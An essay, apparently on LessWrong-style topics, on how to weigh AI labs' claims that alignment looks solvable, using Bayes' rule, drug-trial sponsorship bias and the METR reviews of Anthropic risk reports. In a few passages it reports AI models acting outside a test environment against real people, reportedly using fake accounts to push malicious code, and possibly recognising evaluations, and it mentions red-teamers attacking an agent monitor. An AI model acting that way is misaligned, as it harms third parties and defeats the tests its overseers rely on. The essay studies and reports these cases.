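The survey of shop owners is a fairly close match for asking alignment researchers about their own agendas, because both groups chose their projects and have a lot to lose. The owners had no investor to impress when they answered, so most of them probably meant what they said. If alignment researchers are similar, their private estimates would be inflated too. But a shop owner can look up how many shops fail, while nobody knows how often attempts to align superintelligence succeed.

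### Companies that test their own drugs

An AI company that reports how well its own model behaves is most like a drug company that pays for a trial of its own product. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers on such trials in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Each paper compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. Industry studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that a product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64% of the industry studies would report good results and 67% would reach favourable conclusions.

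The sponsored studies scored no worse on the usual measures of quality and were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. The bias probably enters through choices that these measures don't cover, such as which rival drug to test against or which results to publish. Some of the gap may be real, if companies pay for trials mainly when they have a promising product.

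An AI company has more freedom than a drug company to make such choices, because it designs the tests, runs them and decides what to publish, usually without a regulator's approval. So the bias could easily be larger than in medicine. However, the review covers findings about existing products, so it may help a reader interpret the audit scores in Leike's 2026 post but has little bearing on a forecast about superintelligence.

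### Scientists who forecast their own results

The closest comparison is with medical researchers who predicted the outcome of their own trials. For *Principal Investigators Over-Optimistically Forecast Scientific and Operational Outcomes for Clinical Trials* (2022), Daniel Benjamin, Jonathan Kimmelman and colleagues asked the leaders of newly registered trials how likely their trial was to achieve its main result, recruit enough patients and finish on time. About 17% of those invited replied, 740 in all. Their forecasts were too high on all three questions.

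Benjamin and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The investigators averaged 0.25 for the main result, 0.38 for recruitment and 0.52 for finishing on time, so they would have done better on the last two by always answering 50%. Someone who gave a 72% chance to events that never happened would score 0.52.

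The trial leaders did have some useful knowledge. When a trial that achieved its main result was compared with one that didn't, the leader of the successful trial had given the higher forecast about three times in four. In an earlier study, Benjamin, Kimmelman and others asked 137 cancer specialists to predict the outcomes of trials already under way in their specialty. The specialists gave an average probability of success of 34%, and 40% of the trials succeeded, so as a group they weren't too hopeful. But they were hardly better than chance at telling which trials would succeed.

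The two studies covered different trials, and most of the investigators invited to the larger one never replied, so the contrast is only suggestive. Trials are also easier to forecast than alignment, because they test one treatment against a result chosen in advance, and thousands of earlier trials show how often treatments succeed. Even so, the investigators did worst on timetables. If alignment researchers are like them, their announced deadlines deserve less trust than their views on whether a method will work, and they may be better at identifying the most promising method than at estimating any method's chance of success.

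## How to discount a stated chance of success

Many people dismiss hopeful statements from alignment organizations with an argument like this:

1. The speaker gains from sounding hopeful.
2. The speaker could shade the estimate without anyone noticing.
3. So the speaker probably does shade it.
4. So the true chance of success is lower than the stated one.

There is something to this, but neither conclusion follows from the premises.

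### What a motive can establish

Whether a speaker gains from sounding hopeful depends on the audience. Investors reward hope, while donors have most reason to give when the odds of success look middling and the danger looks large. Some critics think speakers can also gain from sounding alarmed. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls "existential risk" Anthropic's marketing department. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, though Karpf is willing to grant that the concern is genuine. If hope and alarm can both benefit a speaker, a reader has to work out which one a given audience rewards before correcting for it.

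Speakers can usually slant a long-range forecast safely because nobody can check it for years, but slanting facts that an outsider may later see is riskier. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what the nonprofit evaluator METR found in the private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the company was, and outsiders learned this only in November.

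Even a speaker with a motive and an opportunity to exaggerate may not do so. People have consciences, and hardly any documents show someone giving much worse odds in private than in public. The scarcity of such documents doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, though.

The most common mistake is to treat a hopeful statement as evidence for the opposite because the speaker had a motive to make it. A dairy company has every reason to say that milk contains calcium, and milk does contain calcium. A motive makes a statement weaker evidence, and at most makes it worthless. The owner of a thermometer that always reads 20 degrees learns nothing from it about the weather, including whether it is cold. A reader who discounts a hopeful statement completely should go back to whatever they believed before hearing it.

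Critics have motives too. Trent's post includes a request for paid subscriptions, and a nonprofit that campaigns against AI companies needs those companies to look dangerous. A motive alone isn't enough reason to dismiss a claim, because almost everyone writing on the subject has one.

Insiders do know more about how current models behave, as defenders of the companies also argue, but they can be poor judges even of their own work, and nobody has seen the future systems that most of the worry is about. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. According to Brinsa, most of the METR team thought the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, since someone can write code 12 times faster and still wait a week for a training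 run. An outsider who heard only the staff's figure could easily have mistaken it for the company's rate of progress.

### Updating with Bayes' rule

Instead of asking whether to trust a speaker, a reader can ask how much more likely the speaker would be to make this statement if the agenda is going to succeed than if it is going to fail. That number is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

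new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a reader starts by giving an agenda a 10% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 9. Its leader then makes a hopeful statement. The reader thinks the leader would say this 90% of the time if the agenda will succeed and 60% if it will fail, because leaders of projects that fail often sound hopeful too. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the new odds are 1.5 to 9, and the estimate rises only to about 14%.

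Suppose the leader instead admits having no plan. If the reader expects such an admission 10% of the time when the agenda will succeed and 30% of the time when it will fail, the ratio is one third. The odds become 1 to 27, and the estimate falls to about 4%.

All of these inputs are invented. Nobody has measured how often the leaders of doomed alignment projects sound hopeful, and changing the inputs changes the answer considerably.

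| Statement | Chance of hearing it if the agenda will succeed | Chance if it will fail | Starting from 10% | From 30% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful, from someone who is almost always hopeful | 90% | 85% | 11% | 31% | 51% |
| Hopeful, as in the example | 90% | 60% | 14% | 39% | 60% |
| Hopeful, from someone who usually admits trouble | 90% | 30% | 25% | 56% | 75% |
| "No plan", as in the example | 10% | 30% | 4% | 12.5% | 25% |
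| "No plan", when even a successful project might not have one yet | 25% | 30% | 8% | 26% | 45% |

The reader's starting estimate matters at least as much as the speaker's honesty. Two readers who trust a company equally, but start from estimates of 10% and 50%, will end at 14% and 60% after the same hopeful statement. Success rates from other fields can help a reader choose a starting estimate, but only within a wide range.

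The last row is meant to keep readers from making too much of Evan Hubinger's remark in September that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Scientists who solve a hard problem often have no plan until shortly before they solve it, so the lack of one may be only mildly bad news.

### Honest speakers who don't know much

A statement can mislead because the speaker isn't candid, or because the speaker doesn't know the answer. It helps to separate the two.

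Suppose researchers on an agenda that will succeed are privately hopeful 70% of the time, and researchers on one that will fail are privately hopeful 50% of the time. Their private views are therefore only slightly informative, which seems realistic for a problem that nobody has solved. A fraction *h* of speakers are candid and say what they think. The rest are promoters, who sound hopeful whatever they think. The likelihood ratio of a hopeful statement is then

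(1 − 0.3*h*) / (1 − 0.5*h*).

| Share of speakers who are candid | Likelihood ratio of a hopeful statement | Estimate after a hopeful statement, from 10% | Estimate after a gloomy statement, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 10% | Nobody makes one |
| Half | 1.13 | 11.2% | 6.3% |
| Three-quarters | 1.24 | 12.1% | 6.3% |
| All | 1.40 | 13.5% | 6.3% |

Even if every speaker is candid, a hopeful statement raises the estimate from 10% to only 13.5%, because the speakers know so little. Better knowledge would help more than complete candor. If researchers were privately hopeful 90% of the time when their agenda would succeed and 20% of the time when it would fail, a hopeful statement would raise the estimate to 15% even if half of the speakers were promoters. The defenders of insiders therefore have a point, provided the insiders do know something about the chance of success.

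Promoters never make gloomy statements, so a gloomy statement lowers a reader's estimate by the same amount however many promoters there are. This is a reason to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. If an organization's supporters reward alarm, its hopeful statements are the ones that need no discount.

### Which statements deserve more weight

Trent's theory is a problem for this rule, because if talk of danger helps sell AI, a company that admits to danger may be advertising. One way to tell is whether the admission makes the product look impressive, as "Our models may soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity" arguably does but "We left the safety filters off" does not.

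Anthropic made an admission of that second sort in its August risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. In the risk report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Neither disclosure seems likely to help sell shares, so readers can take both more or less at face value.

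An estimate also deserves extra weight if it comes with a date. Someone who privately expects to fail will hesitate to name a year, because people will remember it. A dated estimate therefore belongs nearer to the third row of the first table, which covers statements that are much less likely to be made if the agenda will fail. The date loses most of its value as evidence if it falls after the speaker expects to have left the job, or if the estimate includes no test of success.

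Published reasoning is better still, because readers who can check an argument don't need to trust the person who made it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its case as numbered claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support it, including one about experience with earlier models and another about alignment test results. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, such as "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe", meaning that models may notice they are being tested more often than Anthropic thinks.

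Critics can therefore challenge a particular step, and some have. In a March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly over whether awareness of being tested weakened the alignment results. The question came up again after the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better or may have recognized the test. Outsiders can't settle this yet, but it would help to make the test harder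 to recognize and run it again.

Amodei's recent writing gives readers less to check. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI development has a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice. He writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that things will go well if everyone does their job. The complaint seems fair. Careful developers could face less risk than careless ones and still probably fail. Amodei would have reason to write that the risks depend on people's choices whether or not careful developers were likely to succeed, so the statement should barely change a reader's estimate of success.

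### Amodei's list and Calvin's list

A costly signal is an act that requires too much sacrifice to be worthwhile for someone who doesn't hold the belief it expresses. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, the AI policy advocate who had criticized Anthropic's letter to Congress, asked in effect what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine reasons for doubt. Amodei responded by listing things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year at a commercial cost, and argued they far outweighed Calvin's reasons. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange.

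Amodei's examples include support for California's SB 53 when AI regulation was politically dangerous, strict biological safeguards, and the delay of Claude Mythos. He also cites a clash with the US Department of War, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund. Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude now "leading" 26% of AI development tasks. It also includes Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment to slow down or stop alone if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk.

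Amodei says the spending is ordinary business that predates his call for a slowdown. He defends the policy changes as needed for flexibility, and accepts that the company could have handled some other items better.

Mowshowitz agrees that the costs in Amodei's examples were substantial and doesn't suspect nefarious schemes, but he thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases. An act is a weak signal if the company would have had to do it anyway. Refusing Chinese customers gives up revenue, for example, but a company that cared only about its standing in Washington might refuse them too. Strict biological filters are a better signal, since they presumably block some harmless requests from paying customers. The gap in the contractors' filters doesn't weaken that signal much because it looks more like carelessness than a way of saving money, though carelessness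 is itself a bad sign in a company that hopes to align superintelligence.

Some staff have made a personal sacrifice by pledging equity to charity. Anthropic agreed to match early employees' equity donations three to one, and later reduced the match for people who joined after about mid-2024. A large pledge is good evidence that the giver isn't there only for the money. But the giver still wants a high share price, because the charities will get more, so the pledge does little to remove the incentive to sound hopeful.

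The dropped commitment is probably the most informative item on Calvin's side. A company confident that it could show its models were safe would have lost little by keeping a promise to stop if it couldn't. Dropping the promise suggests that Anthropic saw some chance of having to stop. But the company may also have decided that stopping alone would achieve nothing while rivals carried on, so this is only mild evidence about its view of alignment.

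The last item on Calvin's list, a draft AI safety bill, is useful because Anthropic did not write it for the public. The company shared it with a few congressional offices, and someone leaked it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company wanted the government to be able to ask a court to block a dangerous model, and that the standard of proof should not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He said Anthropic would revise the parts that override state law, and that Amodei's ideas about slowing down were too new to have become policy language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz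 (2026) thinks the provision on blocking models looks like a choice to put business interests first.

The length of either list can't settle the matter, because Anthropic makes thousands of decisions a year and a motivated writer could pick nine that make it look good or bad. A fairer test would be to take every decision of one type, such as the company's positions on bills, and count how often it chose the option that would cost it more money.

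The answer would also be limited as evidence about alignment, because a company can make great sacrifices for safety and still be working on a problem it can't solve. Suppose Amodei's list convinces a reader to raise their estimate of the share of candid speakers at Anthropic from half to three-quarters. In the earlier model, a hopeful statement from the company would then raise a 10% estimate of success to 12.1% instead of 11.2%, and a 50% estimate to 55.4% instead of 53.1%. Proof that Anthropic is sincere would be valuable for other reasons, for instance to a legislator deciding whether to believe its incident reports.

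### Mistakes to avoid

Readers can easily discount the same bias twice. In the first example, the reader already allowed for the leader's incentives by assuming that leaders of doomed projects sound hopeful 60% of the time. If the reader reaches 14% and then halves it "because companies exaggerate", they end up at 7%, below the 10% they started with, and have treated a hopeful statement as evidence against success. A reader may also discount twice by lowering a company's figure because it hires optimists, then lowering it again because its staff all agree, since the hiring may be why they agree.

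Agreement among colleagues also tempts people to count one witness many times. If ten researchers each made a hopeful statement with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and they were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.5^10, or about 58. That would raise an estimate of 10% to over 86%. If all ten were repeating a view that they had formed together, the combined ratio would still be 1.5 and the estimate 14%. For cases in between, statisticians have a rough rule that *n* witnesses whose errors have a correlation of *r* are worth about

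*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With ten witnesses and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.8, and the estimate rises to about 19%. Colleagues at a lab read the same results, own the same shares and came through the same hiring process, so a correlation of 0.5 may be too low. Ten pessimists who learned about alignment from the same few essays don't count as ten witnesses either.

Most people are much better at spotting bias on the side they dislike. Someone who discounts Jan Leike's optimism because Anthropic attracts optimists should also discount Eliezer Yudkowsky's pessimism because MIRI attracts pessimists. Readers can guard against this by choosing the likelihood ratio before finding out whether the speaker is optimistic or pessimistic. They can also imagine the same person saying the opposite and ask how much it would have impressed them. If a reader dismisses a hopeful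 post from Leike because he would write one whatever happened, they should treat a despairing post from him as strong evidence.

### Leike's "solvable", step by step

Leike's January 2026 claim that alignment "increasingly looks solvable" is a good example because he gave reasons for it and admitted to some problems.

Almost any problem is solvable in principle, so the reader first has to decide what the claim means. The natural reading is that Leike's own agenda, building an AI that people can trust to do the remaining research, will probably work. He gave no date, so the reader has to add "in time to matter". Suppose the reader gave this a 10% chance before seeing the post.

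The reader can then weigh each piece of evidence in the post separately. Audit scores improved with each new model during 2025. The reader might expect this 80% of the time if the agenda will succeed and 60% of the time if it will fail, a ratio of 1.33, because developers would train away visible faults in both cases. Leike's colleagues also spent much of 2025 trying to improve models on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. The reader might expect that 40% of the time if the agenda will succeed and 60% if it will fail, a ratio of 0.67. Together, the two pieces of evidence roughly cancel out.

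That leaves Leike's own judgement. He had been hopeful in 2022 and 2023 too, at a different company and partly for different reasons, so his hope in 2026 isn't very surprising. It isn't automatic either, since he was worried enough in early 2025 to write a memo about it. But his judgement already takes account of the audits and the fuzzy tasks, which the reader has just counted. Only what he knows beyond them should count again, so a ratio of 1.1 seems generous. Altogether,

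1.33 × 0.67 × 1.1 = 0.98,

and the estimate stays at about 10%.

A reader who trusts the audits more, and thinks a doomed agenda would produce such scores only 40% of the time, would end at 14%. A reader who thinks the fuzzy tasks are central to the problem, and gives the failure on them a likelihood ratio of 0.5, would end between 7% and 8%. So reasonable readers can finish the same post slightly more or slightly less hopeful, but hardly anyone who started near 10% should conclude that success is likely.

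Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models showed in the 2026 cybersecurity incidents. The right response is to lower the ratio for the audit scores, perhaps from 1.33 to 1.1, which brings the estimate down to about 8%. Also treating the incidents as separate evidence against success would count them twice.

### Polls and forecasts that anyone could check

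Readers have to guess at likelihood ratios because organizations publish so little that would let anyone measure them. Several fairly cheap changes would help.

The simplest method is an anonymous poll of staff. One LessWrong user suggested that Anthropic poll all its employees every quarter on when they expect human-level AI, along with related questions, and publish the results. The poll could easily include a question about the chance of solving alignment by a given date. An outside body should run it and report the full spread of answers and the response rate. It could also break the answers down by seniority, to test Samuel Marks's remark about senior staff. Readers would want to compare the results with the company's public statements, but lawyers would probably object because a plaintiff could do the same.

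A poll that a company runs for its own purposes is much weaker evidence. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that relied on a survey of 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all said no, up to 17% of the whole staff could disagree, at 95% confidence.

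Scored forecasts would give staff a reason to be accurate. Suppose a researcher believes that an event has probability *p* but announces *q*, and the organization uses the same squared-error score as the study of clinical trials, where lower is better. The researcher's expected score is

*p* × (1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a researcher who believes the chance is 60% expects a score of 0.24 if they say 60% and about 0.30 if they say 85%. The 0.24 is there whatever the researcher announces, and the extra 0.06 is the penalty for exaggerating. Over many forecasts, habitual exaggerators would stand out.

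Nobody can score a forecast about aligning superintelligence soon enough for the score to be useful, so the questions have to resolve sooner. Before August, for example, staff could have forecast whether Anthropic would raise its rating of misalignment risk. A bad record on such questions would be a reason to discount someone's view of superintelligence, though a good record wouldn't prove that view right.

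Organizations can also publish their disagreements. Anthropic released two reviews alongside its October 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, by Bowman and colleagues. One review was by its own staff and the other by METR. Anthropic's August 2026 report includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment. Claude's review may catch errors, but Claude isn't a disinterested reviewer, because the report is about whether people can trust it.

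### What outside reviewers can do

Outside reviews can help readers judge a developer's risk estimates. METR lists five reviews it has done of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In the May review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Readers could therefore accept Anthropic's conclusion while giving less weight to the argument for it, which few could have known to do without the review.

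In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Preparing for a review can turn up problems before the reviewers read anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that while Anthropic was assembling records to share with METR, it found the fourth incident in transcripts that its first search for break-ins had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

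Reviewers can also test a safety system themselves instead of reading about it. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misalignment, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in March.

The main weakness of these arrangements is that the company decides what the public sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is sensible, especially to anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to describe where redactions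 mattered, but readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted by Brinsa).

The terms vary between reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed the entire misalignment review by Jurkovic and colleagues. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* without a right to approve its publication, though METR warns that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. METR also needs companies to keep giving it access, which discourages harshness, and needs donors who care about AI risk, which discourages complacency. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months.

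All of these reviews cover existing models. No outside reviewer seems to have examined a company's view of whether it will solve alignment. A reviewer could do this without seeing trade secrets, by polling the alignment staff anonymously and publishing how far their median answer was from the impression the company's public statements give.
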